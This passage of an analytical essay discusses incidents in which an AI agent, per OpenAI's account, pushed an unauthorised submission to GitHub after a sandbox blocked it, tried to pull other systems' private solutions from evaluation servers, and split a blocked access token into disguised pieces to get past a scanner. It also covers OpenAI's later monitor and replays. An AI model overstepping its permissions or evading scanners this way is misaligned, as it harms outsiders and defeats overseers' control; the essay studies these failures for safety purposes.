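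A score for the training method would have counted this run as a success, but a check on side effects would have flagged the GitHub submission as an unauthorised change visible to outsiders. Earlier models had also tried to submit but gave up when the sandbox stopped them, so the new model's greater persistence improved its work and also made the violation possible.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The closure made the page look as it had before but did not withdraw the information, so it fails Waghmare and Sufi's third condition.

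Recovery training might not have helped, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model regarded the upload as a mistake. It had followed one instruction and violated another. An agent tries to repair a mistake only if it recognises that something is wrong, so the errors it trains on need to include violated restrictions as well as damaged files.

Honest reporting would not have been enough either. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked its access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner, so it would have passed a test of truthful reporting even though it failed to stop.

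OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it for the user to review. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed, including the attempt to kill every process, to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original misbehaviour. The replays also tested the model and the monitor together, so they can't show how much of the improvement would remain without the monitor.
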